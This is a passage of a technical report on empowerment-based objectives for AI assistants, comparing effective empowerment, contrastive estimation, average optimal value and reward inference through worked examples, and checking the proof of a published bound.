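Entropic choice is only the first term of the mutual information, H(S′) − H(S′ | A). It omits the second term, the uncertainty that remains once the agent's actions are known. In a deterministic world the second term is zero, so the two measures agree. In the lift that ignores its buttons, entropic choice is 1 bit because the floor varies, but the mutual information is 0. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of measures based only on which states are accessible in *When Assisting One Disempowers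 Another*. A state can remain accessible because someone else brings it about, even after the person's own actions stop having an effect.

### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, keep the second term, so their assistant has to observe the person's actions as well as the states. Like entropic choice, their measure depends on how the person actually behaves. They call it effective empowerment:

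𝓔(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[Σ γᵗ I(aₜᴴ; s⁺ | sₜ)], summed over all time steps t

Here πᴴ and πᴿ are the policies of the person and the robot, aₜᴴ is the person's action at time t, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The look-ahead continues past each step with probability γ, so it averages about 10 steps when γ = 0.9. The mutual information is high when different actions by the person lead to clearly different futures.

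The sum over time makes the assistant plan ahead. Suppose the person's influence would stay at 0.5 bits per step if the assistant did nothing. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 5 bits. Suppose the assistant could instead spend three steps moving a box. The person would have no influence during those steps, but the person's influence would be 1 bit per step from then on. That total is 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3 bits, so the assistant moves the box. Myers and colleagues also tried an assistant that considers only the current step, and it performed far worse.

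Yang and colleagues define effective empowerment slightly differently. They measure how much information a sequence of H actions gives about the state H steps later, add this up along the trajectory, and estimate it from simulated rollouts.

### Learning the reward by contrast

The mutual information in this formula is an average of log ratios:

log [P(s⁺ | s, aᴴ) / P(s⁺ | s)]

The ratio compares how likely a future state is after the person's action with how likely it was before anyone knew that action. Estimating both probabilities directly is difficult when a state is an image or has many parts. Myers and colleagues' algorithm, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), avoids this by training neural networks to produce three vectors, which the paper calls representations:

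- φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) represents the current state together with the actions of the robot and the person.
- φ′(s, aᴿ) represents the state and the robot's action, without the person's action.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

The inner product of two vectors, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, scores how well a present situation and a later state go together.

The networks learn these scores from a matching task. ESR takes a batch of moments from recorded experience, pairs each with a state that followed it, and shuffles the later states. A contrastive loss is small when the scores match each moment to its own later state and each later state to its own moment. ESR uses one such loss to align φ with ψ and another to align φ′ with ψ. When the person's action affects the future, matching is easier with φ than with φ′, because only φ includes that action.

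After enough training, the two scores for a future state g approximate

φ · ψ(g) = log [P(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / P(g)] − log C₁

φ′ · ψ(g) = log [P(g | s, aᴿ) / P(g)] − log C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels P(g), the overall frequency of the future state. Apart from a constant that does not affect which policy is best, what remains is the log ratio in the definition of mutual information. The assistant's reward is therefore

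r = (φ − φ′) · ψ(g)

For example, suppose that 10% of all later states in the data lie beyond a certain door. From the current position, with the assistant holding the door open, 30% of later states lie beyond it. If the person steps towards the door, this rises to 60%. Ignoring the constants and using natural logarithms, the first score is ln(60/10) = ln 6 = 1.79 and the second is ln(30/10) = ln 3 = 1.10. The assistant's reward is the difference, 0.69. If the assistant keeps the door shut, the person's step doesn't change their chance of ending up beyond it, so the two scores are equal and the reward is 0.

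A single reward can be negative when the person ends up in a state that their action made less likely, but the average reward cannot be negative if the estimates are exact. The reward is also noisy because it depends on which future state the algorithm samples. Myers and colleagues derived a version that averages over possible futures, but it requires the vectors ψ to follow a Gaussian distribution and worked less well in practice.

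Training starts with random networks and a random policy for the assistant. The assistant and the person act together, and the algorithm stores what happened. It then improves the three representations with the contrastive losses, computes rewards from the representations, and adjusts the assistant's policy to earn more reward. These steps repeat until the policy converges. Since a new policy changes what the person's actions can achieve, the assistant needs new experience as it learns. In the experiments, it got this experience by acting with a simulated person.

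The theory doesn't require the robot's action as an input to φ and φ′, but Myers and colleagues included it and found that it helped most in the harder grid worlds. They suggest that including the action reduces uncertainty about the future, which makes the matching task easier.

### Possible influence and actual influence

Effective empowerment can never exceed capacity, because capacity is the maximum over all ways the person could behave and their actual behaviour is one of those ways. The difference between them affects which policies an assistant prefers. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' world of seven switches and four goals, capacity favours the robot policy that blocks every goal, but the ranking reverses if one measures the information that the person's behaviour actually generates. This table assumes that the four goals are equally likely and that the person pursues each one without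 randomness:

| What responds to the person | Capacity | Information actually generated |
|---|---|---|
| Seven switches, with all goals blocked | 9 bits | 0 bits |
| Four goals, with all switches frozen | 3.7 bits | 2 bits |

The person doesn't need the switches and never touches them, so they add nothing to the second measure. The 2 bits in the bottom row come from the choice among four goals.

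This result depends on observing a person whose goals vary. Someone who always wants the same thing and pursues it without randomness generates no information under either robot policy, because their actions never vary. An assistant that maximized effective empowerment would then have no reason to unblock the goal. Random behaviour raises the score, because effective empowerment counts any influence the person exercises, whether or not it serves a goal. A person who idly flipped switches, choosing among the eight options with equal probability at each step, would generate the full 9 bits.

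Myers and colleagues prefer effective empowerment partly because an assistant can observe the person's current behaviour but has no data on the more capable behaviour that capacity allows for. However, effective empowerment doesn't count an option the person has never tried, even if it would be useful to them, while capacity counts it immediately.

AvE's variance proxy simulates random actions, so it fits neither definition exactly. Capacity requires searching for the best distribution of actions, and effective empowerment requires using the person's own distribution. Myers and colleagues class AvE with the methods based on capacity, while Yang and colleagues describe it as using effective empowerment.

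### What each method needs to know

The methods need different information to calculate the assistant's reward:

| Method | The person's possible actions | Observations of their actions | A simulator or world model | Experience with the current assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact capacity, counting or variance | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Discrete or entropic choice | No | No, only of states | No | No, but it needs observed transitions |
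| ESR | Only those the person takes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bayesian reward inference | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |

The last column covers only the reward. The assistants built by Du, Franzmeyer, Myers and their colleagues all learn their policies by trial and error, so they need practice even when a simulator supplies the reward. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids the need for practice by training a language model on recorded human text to complete the predictable parts.

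A simulator can also introduce errors. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from an estimate based on a model of the world, which is only as accurate as the model. If an assistant's simulator wrongly includes a staircase that the person cannot climb, the assistant will count the floor above as a place they can reach. ESR avoids such errors by learning from what actually happened, but it has to see every action the person takes. Myers and colleagues list this as a main limitation because those actions may be hard to observe. They also assume that the person and the assistant see the same state.

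Reward inference shares several of these requirements. The Boltzmann formula compares the action a person took with every action they could have taken, so the assistant has to know both. It also needs the value of each action under each goal, which usually comes from a model of the world. Some methods don't need such a model. One algorithm, which Myers and colleagues compared with ESR, recovers the reward from a value function learned from behaviour.

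Reward inference can use recordings made before the assistant existed, but those recordings may not show what the person wants. Franzmeyer and colleagues left inverse reinforcement learning out of their comparisons because it relies on expert demonstrations, and in their games the expert's best behaviour depends on what the assistant does. A person behind a locked door can't demonstrate what they would do on the other side. A Bayesian assistant can learn from imperfect behaviour, such as waiting at the door, but only if it has a set of candidate goals and a model of how each goal leads to action. None of the empowerment estimators needs a set of candidate goals, although AvE needs assumptions about what the person is able to do.

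## When does more control mean more expected reward?

An empowerment objective does not include reward, so any reward it brings the person is a by-product of the control they gain. In the simplest case, more control always brings more reward. The derivation and small numerical examples below are original calculations from the definitions, while results from the literature are attributed by name.

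Take a world with N states. The assistant makes one move and then leaves. Its move determines how many states the person can reach, and n is that number. The person wants to be in one particular state, which is equally likely to be any of the N, and earns 1 for getting there and 0 otherwise. They are competent, so they get there whenever it is possible. The chance that the goal is among the n reachable states is n/N, which gives

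expected reward = n / N

empowerment = log₂ n

Empowerment and expected reward both rise with n, so the two objectives rank the assistant's moves in the same order. Each extra bit of empowerment doubles the expected reward. If N is 20, a move that leaves 4 states within reach gives 2 bits of empowerment and an expected reward of 0.2, while a move that leaves 8 gives 3 bits and an expected reward of 0.4.

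The four doors fit this case. The building's four places are the spot where the person stands, the rooms behind A and B, and the place that both C and D lead to. If each is equally likely to be the goal, opening B gives an expected reward of 2/4, and opening B and C gives 3/4. Opening A or D as well adds nothing to either score. Du and colleagues argue that more empowerment makes it easier for people to reach whatever goal they have, and that is true here.

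The derivation assumes that the result of every move is certain, that all goals are equally likely and equally valuable, that effort and delay don't reduce reward, and that the person makes no mistakes. If any one of these assumptions is dropped, more control may not mean more expected reward.

### When chance plays a part

Suppose the assistant can either leave the person with exactly 4 reachable states or take a gamble that leaves 1 or 9 with equal probability. The gamble leaves 5 on average, so its expected reward is 5/N, compared with 4/N for the safe move. But average empowerment is higher for the safe move, at log₂ 4 = 2 bits, than for the gamble, at ½ log₂ 1 + ½ log₂ 9 ≈ 1.58 bits.

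The logarithm causes the disagreement. Going from 1 state to 4 adds 2 bits, but going from 4 to 9 adds only 1.17, so losing options lowers empowerment by more than gaining the same number raises it. An assistant that plans ahead to maximize average empowerment, as AvE does, would therefore favor the safer action. In this example, averaging 2 to the power of 𝓔 instead of 𝓔 would restore the agreement, because 2 to the power of 𝓔 is the number of reachable states.

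Some researchers want this caution. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power as

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

Here C(g) is the discounted probability that the person attains goal g, and ζ is a parameter greater than 1. Someone who can attain any of k goals for sure has log₂ k bits of power, as with empowerment. When the result of a move is uncertain, the formula gives extra weight to the outcomes that leave people with little power, because Heitzig and Potham want the assistant to reduce uncertainty. The following table applies it to the gamble, with one person, all the aversion parameters set to 1, and only the moment after the move counted:

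| Objective | 4 states for sure | Even chance of 1 or 9 | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 4/N | 5/N | Gamble |
| Average empowerment | 2 bits | 1.58 bits | Safe move |
| Heitzig and Potham's power | 2 bits | 0.85 bits | Safe move |

Avoiding leaving anyone with a single option lowers the chance of success for a person with one all-or-nothing goal. A designer may still have good reasons to avoid it.

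Chance can also affect the person's own actions. Suppose one panel has eight buttons, each of which takes the person to a different room half the time and otherwise does nothing. A second panel has three buttons that always work. The person may press only one button, once. The unreliable panel gives an expected reward of 8 × ½ / N = 4/N, and the reliable one gives 3/N. But the reliable panel gives more empowerment, 1.58 bits against 1.5, because half the presses on the unreliable panel carry 3 bits and the rest carry none.

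Heitzig and Potham's measure favours the reliable panel more strongly. With ζ = 2, their preferred value, each unreliable room counts for only ¼, so the eight together give 1 bit. They take it as an axiom that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes should count as more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses. With ζ = 1, which this axiom rules out, the sum inside the logarithm would be N times the expected reward when goals are equally likely.

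### When some goals are likelier than others

If goals differ in probability, the expected reward of a move is the total probability of the goals it puts within reach. Suppose there are ten possible goals. Two of them have a probability of 45% each, and the other eight share the remaining 10%. The assistant can open the way either to the two likely goals or to the eight unlikely ones:

| The assistant opens the way to | Expected reward | Empowerment |
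|---|---|---|
| The two likely goals | 0.9 | 1 bit |
| The eight unlikely goals | 0.1 | 3 bits |

Maximizing empowerment here gives the person only one ninth of the reward they could otherwise expect. Smaller inequalities do no harm, because opening the way to the eight is still better unless the other two together hold more than half the probability. Each of the two would then be more than four times as likely as each of the eight.

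Goals can also differ in value, in which case each should be weighted by its probability times its reward. An emergency exit that someone needs one time in a hundred, but that is then worth 100 times as much as an ordinary destination, should get the same weight as an ordinary destination they want every time. Empowerment gives every distinguishable state the same weight.

Effective empowerment does better in this example because it depends on what the person does. Assume that they go to their goal if they can and otherwise stay where they are. Their behaviour generates 1.37 bits with the two likely goals open and 0.77 bits with the eight unlikely goals open, so maximizing effective empowerment leads to the right move. But if a single goal had the whole 90% probability, the person's behaviour with that goal open would be so predictable that it would generate only 0.47 bits, and maximizing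 effective empowerment would mean opening the eight unlikely goals instead. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al.) proves a bound that connects effective empowerment to average reward, but the proof assumes that the possible rewards are spread evenly over states.

### Costs and mistakes

If a person would rather reach a goal sooner, expected reward also depends on how far away the destinations are. Suppose one move gives the person access to four destinations one step away, and another gives access to six destinations ten steps away. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the expected rewards are 4 × 0.9 / N = 3.6/N and 6 × 0.9¹⁰ / N = 2.1/N, so the nearby four are better. If empowerment counts the destinations that the person can reach within ten steps, it is higher for the distant six, at 2.58 bits against 2. With a shorter horizon, it doesn't count the distant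 six at all. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) objects to empowerment partly because it requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, which doesn't reflect the discount factor.

The assistant's effort may also carry a penalty. AvE weighs this penalty against empowerment with the coefficient c, which sets how much reward a bit is worth, but no single value of c is right in general. Suppose a person has ten equally likely goals and can reach one of them at the start. Each additional goal the assistant makes reachable raises the expected reward by 0.1, so the assistant should make all ten reachable if the penalty is 0.05 per goal and add none if it is 0.15. But the gain in empowerment shrinks from 1 bit for the second goal to 0.15 bits for the tenth. With c = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.05, the assistant stops when three goals are reachable. With c = 0.4, it correctly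 makes all ten reachable at that penalty, but at a penalty of 0.15 it wrongly continues until four are reachable.

People's mistakes raise a different problem, because a longer list of options gives them more ways to go wrong. Consider a Boltzmann-rational person who chooses from a menu of k options, where the option they want has value 1 and the others have value 0. They choose correctly with probability

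eᵝ / (eᵝ + k − 1)

With β = 2, someone whose goal is on the menu succeeds 60% of the time with six options and 28% with twenty. Empowerment still rises from 2.58 to 4.32 bits because it doesn't account for mistakes.

Whether the longer menu lowers expected reward depends on how likely the person is to want one of the extra fourteen options. If the person never wants them, expected reward falls from 0.60 to 0.28. If all twenty options are equally likely to be the goal, the short menu leaves out most of the possible goals and gives an expected reward of only 0.18, so the longer menu is better despite the extra mistakes.

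Heitzig and Potham calculate that an assistant using their measure would offer such a person about (eᵝ − 1) / (ζ − 1) options. With ζ = 2, that is about 6 options when β = 2 and about 19 when β = 3. They contrast this with an assistant that maximizes empowerment, which would offer as many options as possible. The number of options under their measure grows without limit as ζ approaches 1, so it depends on their preference for reliability as well as on the person's mistakes. If all goals are equally likely, adding options always increases expected reward in this model of a person.

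### A measure of control that equals expected reward

Each of these disagreements arises because empowerment leaves out something that the person's reward depends on. Turner and colleagues define control in terms of reward from the start. Their average optimal value is

V*_D(s) = E[V*_R(s)], averaged over reward functions R drawn from the goal distribution D

V*_R(s) is the value a perfectly competent agent could obtain from state s if R were its reward function. If the assistant makes one move and a competent person then takes over, this average is by construction the person's expected reward. The average is 5/N for the gamble and 0.9 for opening the way to the two likely goals. It also accounts for delay, because the value function includes the discount factor.

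Turner and colleagues normalize the average to obtain a measure they call POWER:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front converts the result to a per-step scale, which keeps it finite as γ approaches 1.

If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. With k such states to choose from, its POWER is k/(k + 1).

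With these values, the safe move is now better than the gamble for a person who finds some value in every place. Four states for sure give an expected reward of 0.8, while an even chance of 1 or 9 gives (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7. Playing safe is a mistake only if the person has an all-or-nothing goal, as in the original example. Whether the safe move that maximizes empowerment helps or harms the person therefore depends on the distribution of goals, and empowerment includes no explicit assumption about that distribution.

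POWER also captures control that a count of end states misses. Suppose two buildings each have two staircases and two upstairs rooms. In the first building, each staircase leads to a different room. In the second, both staircases lead to a landing that opens onto both rooms. A person has 1 bit of empowerment in either building, whether the horizon ends on the stairs or in the rooms. But someone who likes the view from the left staircase and wants to end up in the right-hand room can have both only in the second building. Turner and colleagues give an abstract version of this example and add that empowerment might handle such cases if it measured information about whole trajectories.

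To use average optimal value, a designer must choose a goal distribution, and the result can depend entirely on that choice. Turner and colleagues point out that even an inescapable dead end has maximal POWER if the distribution puts all the reward there. For cases where nobody knows which states carry the reward, they prove that if state A's options include a copy of state B's, A has at least as much POWER as B under at least half of the ways of rearranging the rewards among the states.

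In the earlier example with ten goals, there are 45 ways to choose which two are the likely ones. In 28 of them both likely goals are in the group of eight, in 16 each group contains one, and in only one are both in the group of two. Opening the way to the eight gives the higher expected reward in the first 44 cases, by 53.75% to 46.25% when each group contains one likely goal. An assistant with no idea which goals are likely is therefore right to give the person more options. But Turner and colleagues note that some arrangements may be more likely than others, and a designer who knows that people usually want the goals in the group of two has no reason to consider the other 44 cases.

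A higher average can also leave most people slightly worse off. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and another to a state with 0.67, but the second move is optimal for two thirds of reward functions because the first is a detour for most goals. The first move still has the higher average optimal value because the minority who benefit from it gain more than the majority lose.

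The measure also assumes a perfectly competent person. In principle, anyone can choose a winning lottery ticket, but Turner and colleagues think it would be wrong to say a buyer has the power to win with high probability. To allow for limited ability, they replace the optimal policy with the policy an agent would actually follow for each reward function.

They illustrate this with two states in an environment with an astronomically large number of actions. From the first state, the agent can easily reach two endings. From the second, it can easily reach one, and can reach two more only if it finds the single right action for each. If each ending's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a perfectly competent agent does better in the second state, where its expected reward is 0.75 rather than 0.67. An agent that will never find the rare actions does better in the first, where its expected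 reward is 0.67 rather than 0.5.

For an assistant, the rule for what a person would do with each reward function is a human model. A measure of control therefore needs both a goal distribution and a human model to track the expected reward of real people. Reward inference also relies mainly on these two, but an assistant that maximizes control doesn't have to update the goal distribution by watching the particular person it is helping.

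### Why an exact assistance game can't do worse on average

An assistant that does watch the person can use the same ingredients to better effect. Let J(π) be the person's expected reward when the assistant follows policy π, averaged over the goal distribution, the behaviour that the human model predicts, and chance. An exact solution to the assistance game for that human model is a policy π* with the highest possible J. The policy that maximizes empowerment, π_E, is one of the policies the solution competes with, so

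J(π*) ≥ J(π_E)

This follows from the definition of a maximum. The exact solution, π*, still keeps several of the person's options open if doing so gives the highest expected reward.

The result concerns averages, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment can still do better in a particular case. If the assistant is 90% sure that a person wants X and acts on it, the one person in ten who wants Y would have been better off with an assistant that kept both options open. An assistant that knew the goal from the start would do at least as well as π*, which has to infer it. Du and colleagues used such an assistant, which they call an oracle, as the upper limit in their comparison, and acknowledge that their method can't outperform it.

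Empowerment can earn more reward on average only if one of the premises fails. The first premise is that the model is right, including the goal distribution, the human model and the assumed effects of actions. An optimal pair of policies, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, also requires the person and the robot to coordinate perfectly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the robot's policy in the pair is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. When there are several optimal pairs, the robot and the person may also follow policies from different pairs. The robot's best response to an accurate human model avoids both problems.

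The other premise is that the solution is exact, which it rarely is. For a game with five actions per player and ten possible goals, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update* cuts the search from nearly 49 million combinations per step to five by keeping only the person's optimal response to each robot action. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, planning over beliefs is still too slow for a robot to do while helping someone, even with an exponential improvement like this.

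A simple policy can earn more reward than an approximate method. For instance, the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues guarantee only about 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair, so a simple policy that reliably earns more than that could beat an algorithm that does no better than its guarantee. When an empowerment assistant earns more than an inference assistant in an experiment, the inference assistant either had a wrong model or didn't make the best use of a correct one.

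### Delivering a guess or clearing the way

A small decision problem shows when acting on an inferred goal is worth the risk. A person wants either X or Y. The assistant can deliver the goal it considers more likely, which gives a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Or it can clear the way to both goals and let the person do the rest, which gives a reward of 0.8 in either case because the person has to make some effort.

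If b is the assistant's belief in the likelier goal, delivering earns b on average, so it is the better choice only when b is above 0.8. The table uses the beliefs calculated earlier for β = 1:

| Consistent actions seen | Belief b | Expected reward for delivering | Expected reward for clearing the way | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Clear the way |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 | Clear the way |
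| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 | Deliver |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | Deliver |

An assistant that maximizes empowerment clears the way in every row, because this leaves the person a choice of two outcomes, or 1 bit, while delivering settles the outcome for them and leaves 0 bits. This comparison doesn't depend on b, so evidence about the goal never changes the assistant's decision. At a belief of 0.50, it earns 0.30 more than an assistant that always delivers its best guess, and at a belief of 0.95 it earns 0.15 less. If each of these beliefs occurs in half of all cases, always clearing the way averages 0.80, always delivering averages 0.725, and following the threshold averages 0.875.

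The threshold depends on the payoffs. If clearing the way earns v and a wrong delivery costs the person ℓ, delivering is better only when

b > (v + ℓ) / (1 + ℓ)

With v = 0.8 and ℓ = 1, the threshold rises to 0.9. If the person can finish the job almost as easily as the assistant, v is close to 1 and the assistant should hardly ever deliver. If the person can't finish it at all, v is 0, and when ℓ is also 0 the assistant should act on even a weak guess.

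The assistant takes longer to reach the threshold when there are more possible goals. With ten equally likely goals instead of two, its belief in each one starts at 0.1. If each action suits exactly one goal and β is 1, it needs four consistent actions rather than two to get above 0.8. The rule also relies on the assistant's belief being accurate. An assistant that is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time will deliver and earn 0.60 on average.

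The office-supplies game has the same structure, because the robot either makes 90 items of one kind or hedges by making 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that will learn nothing more about θ, the value of a paperclip, should act as if θ equaled its average under the robot's belief. Making 50 of each is always worth 50, and making 90 paperclips is worth 90 times that average. Making 90 paperclips is therefore better than hedging only if the average is above 5/9, or about 0.56, and making 90 staples is better only if it is below 4/9.

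In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two staples whenever θ is below one third. A robot that sees two staples estimates θ at one sixth on average, so it makes 90 staples, worth 75 on average. When θ lies between one third and two thirds, the person makes one of each, and the robot's estimate is one half. Ninety items of one kind would then be worth 45 on average, so the robot hedges by making both kinds. Hedging earns only 50 of a possible 90 in this game, so the robot commits to a guess on much weaker evidence than in the case of X and Y.

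### Weighting control by the current belief

Instead of choosing between the two approaches, an assistant can measure control over the goals it considers likely. The simplest version multiplies the person's chance of attaining each goal by the assistant's current belief in that goal and adds up the results:

score = Σ b(g) × C(g), summed over all possible goals g

For X and Y, clearing the way makes C equal to 0.8 for both goals, so it scores 0.8 whatever the assistant believes. Delivering the more likely goal makes C equal to 1 for that goal and 0 for the other, so it scores b. The assistant delivers when b is above 0.8, as it would under the expected-reward rule. If it learned nothing and kept its belief at 0.5, it would always clear the way, like the empowerment maximizer.

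Heitzig and Potham propose a hybrid of this kind but don't test it. In their main method, the assistant counts all possible goals equally and never forms a belief about which one a person has. In their conclusion, they suggest replacing the plain sum in their measure of power with an average over a belief that changes as the assistant learns. Designers could then adjust how quickly the assistant learns and unlearns to get anything from a purely empowering system to a pure assistant.

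Setting the exponent ζ to 2 would change the result. Clearing the way would score 0.8² = 0.64, while delivering would still score b. The assistant would then deliver at any belief b above 0.64, and between 0.64 and 0.8 it would lose expected reward by acting too soon. A preference for reliable outcomes can make an assistant take over sooner, because a delivered goal is certain if the guess is right.

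A slower learning rate has the opposite effect. One way to slow learning is to multiply the odds by the square root of the usual factor after each observation. With β = 1, the assistant then needs three consistent actions instead of two to raise its probability above 0.8. The delay reduces reward somewhat if the assistant's human model is accurate, but if the model is overconfident, it gives the person more time to correct a wrong guess before the assistant acts on it.

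Du and colleagues suggest switching between inference and empowerment rather than blending them. In their grid world, an assistant that relied on inference sometimes put a block on top of the person's goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both were stuck. Switching to empowerment at that point would lead the assistant to move the block off the goal, because that gives the person more places to go. The assistant would need a way to detect that it was stuck. For example, it could switch after the person has stood still for a set time.

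## What does the theorem on effective empowerment prove?

An assistant trained with ESR, the contrastive method described earlier, never sees the person's reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a theoretical reason to expect that it will help anyway. Theorem 3.1 in that paper links effective empowerment, the information that the person's actual behaviour generates about future states, to the reward the person receives. Myers and colleagues believe it is the first formal link between the two. For a long enough horizon, meaning a discount factor γ close enough to 1, the theorem states that

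√𝓔 ≤ (β / e) × J

Here 𝓔 is effective empowerment in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats), β is the Boltzmann parameter from the human model, and e is about 2.718. J is the person's expected total reward, averaged over the reward functions they might have. This average can describe one person whose goal is unknown, or a population of people with different goals.

The numerical checks and alternative derivations below are original to this report. They show gaps in the published proof, but the theorem may still be true.

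### What the theorem assumes

The theorem first assumes that the person's reward gives each state a non-negative score, that the scores add up to 1, and that every such list of scores is equally likely. With three states, for example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is as likely as (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The set of all such lists is called a simplex. Under this assumption, no state is more likely than another to be the person's goal. The reward for a step in a state is the state's score times 1 − γ, which keeps the discounted total between 0 and 1 however long the horizon is.

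The printed formula for this assumption differs slightly from that description. It subtracts 1/|S| from every reward, where |S| is the number of states, which gives a mean of −γ/|S| rather than the zero stated in the text. With ten states and γ = 0.99, the person's total reward could never exceed −9, and the inequality would fail because a square root cannot be negative. The proof uses values between 0 and 1, so the calculations below do too.

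The second assumption, ergodicity, is that the person can eventually reach every state. The proof uses a stronger consequence of ergodicity, which is that the person's current position and next few actions don't affect where they end up in the long run. An assistant violates this condition if it permanently locks someone in a room or makes an irreversible choice on their behalf.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and takes the assistant's policy into account. ESR itself doesn't need this assumption, because it can measure effective empowerment even for someone who follows no reward function.

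### A floor under the person's reward

The theorem is easier to interpret when rearranged:

J ≥ (e / β) × √𝓔

Effective empowerment sets a lower bound on a person's average reward. If 𝓔 is 0.04 nats and β is 1, the average reward is at least 0.54. For the same 𝓔, the bound falls to 0.11 when β = 5 and 0.05 when β = 10. People with a higher β make fewer mistakes and usually get more reward, so the guarantee is weakest for the people who need the least help.

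A person can earn less reward with the assistant that has the higher floor. Suppose β is 1 and one assistant gives the person 0.04 nats of effective empowerment, while another gives them 0.01. The floors are 0.54 and 0.27. The theorem allows the person to earn 0.6 with the first assistant and 0.9 with the second. Maximizing effective empowerment would then mean choosing the first, even though the person could earn more with the second.

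Theorem 3.1 does not show that maximizing empowerment also maximizes reward, because it neither gives a matching upper limit on J nor proves that the two objectives rank assistants in the same order. It also does not compare an assistant that maximizes empowerment with one that infers the person's reward.

### Information as distance

Myers and colleagues explain geometrically why effective empowerment measures control. In a world with three states, any forecast of the future is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Each action the person could take leads to a different forecast, so the possible actions give a set of points that span a polygon. If the person's choice makes little difference, the points lie close together and the polygon is small. The polygon grows when an assistant moves an obstacle out of the person's way.

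Distance in this picture is Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The mutual information between action and future is the average distance from the points to their centre, with each point weighted by how often the person takes the corresponding action. But the paper equates mutual information with the distance to the furthest point.

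The two agree only if every action the person uses is equally far from the centre, and no unused action is further away. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm works towards this condition when it calculates capacity, but a person's actual behaviour need not satisfy it. Suppose a passenger in a working lift presses one button 90% of the time and the other 10%. The common press is 0.15 bits from the centre and the rare one is 3.32 bits away. The mutual information is their weighted average, 0.47 bits. If the passenger pressed each button half the time, both distances and the mutual information would be 1 bit.

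The stated equality therefore holds for capacity but not, in general, for effective empowerment. The proof of Theorem 3.1 does not depend on it.

### From future states to the person's goal

The first main step of the proof shows that an action carries at most as much information about the distant future as it does about the person's reward. The second is meant to bound the information about reward in terms of the reward the person earns.

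The first step relies on ergodicity. Over a long enough horizon, the direct effect of any single action fades, but the person still has the same reward function and keeps acting on it. An action can therefore help an observer predict the distant future only by revealing what the person wants. Myers and colleagues write this as a chain:

action → reward → distant future state

The arrow from action to reward means that someone who already knew the reward would learn nothing more about the distant future from the action. It does not mean that actions cause goals. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, information can only be lost along such a chain, so the action carries at least as much information about the reward as about the future state.

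Suppose someone prefers either the kitchen or the workshop, with equal probability, and at any moment chooses the preferred room 73% of the time. If they walk into the kitchen today, an observer can raise the probability that they will be there on a given day next year from 50% to about 61%. The action provides 0.111 nats of information about the preference and 0.023 nats about next year's location. If someone else had pushed them into the kitchen, the probability would have stayed at 50%. Today's step is evidence of a lasting preference, but it has no effect on where the person will be next year.

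This differs from control in the usual sense, as when a passenger's choice of button determines where the lift goes. Mutual information includes both kinds of dependence. As the horizon grows, only the part that an assistant could use to infer the person's goal remains in the proof.

The amount of information also depends on what the observer remembers. The main definition of effective empowerment conditions only on the current state, while the proof conditions on the full history of states and actions. In the example, an observer who remembers everything learns the person's preference over time, so later actions reveal less and less. In total, the actions can reveal at most ln 2 (about 0.69) nats about which of two rooms the person prefers.

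An observer who sees only the current room can't see earlier actions, so the same preference counts repeatedly as new information. Each action provides about 0.015 nats of information about the distant future, and with γ = 0.99 the discounted total from this source alone is about 1.5 nats. Myers and colleagues note that the two definitions agree if the state records the history. Otherwise, the theorem bounds a different quantity from the one in the main definition.

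### From information to reward

The second step starts from the entropy of a Boltzmann-rational choice. If all k options had the same value, the person would choose among them at random, and the entropy would be ln k. Any preference among the options lowers it. When values lie between 0 and 1, Lemma B.2 limits this shortfall:

ln k − H ≤ (β / e)²

The proof of the lemma assumes that entropy is lowest when one option has value 1 and the rest have value 0, which is not always true. With ten options and β = 1, entropy is about 0.07 nats below its maximum if one option has value 1, but about 0.11 nats below if five do. The lemma is still correct. As β increases, this shortfall grows at a rate of β times the variance of the chosen option's value. That variance is at most ¼ because the values lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall is at most β²/8, which is slightly less than (β/e)².

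The limit becomes loose when β is large, because it grows with β² while the shortfall cannot exceed ln k. For two options worth 1 and 0, with β = 5, the shortfall is 0.65 nats and the limit is 3.4 nats.

Lemma B.3 brings in the person's reward, and this is where the printed proof has its most serious gap. Lemma B.2 supports a limit of (β/e)² on the information that an action gives about the reward. The proof instead prints

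(β / e × expected advantage)²

where the advantage is how much more the person's chosen action is worth than a random one. It then replaces the advantage with the full expected value of the chosen action, which gives a weaker limit. But both quantities are at most 1, so multiplying by either can only lower the limit. Lemma B.2 does not justify a lower limit.

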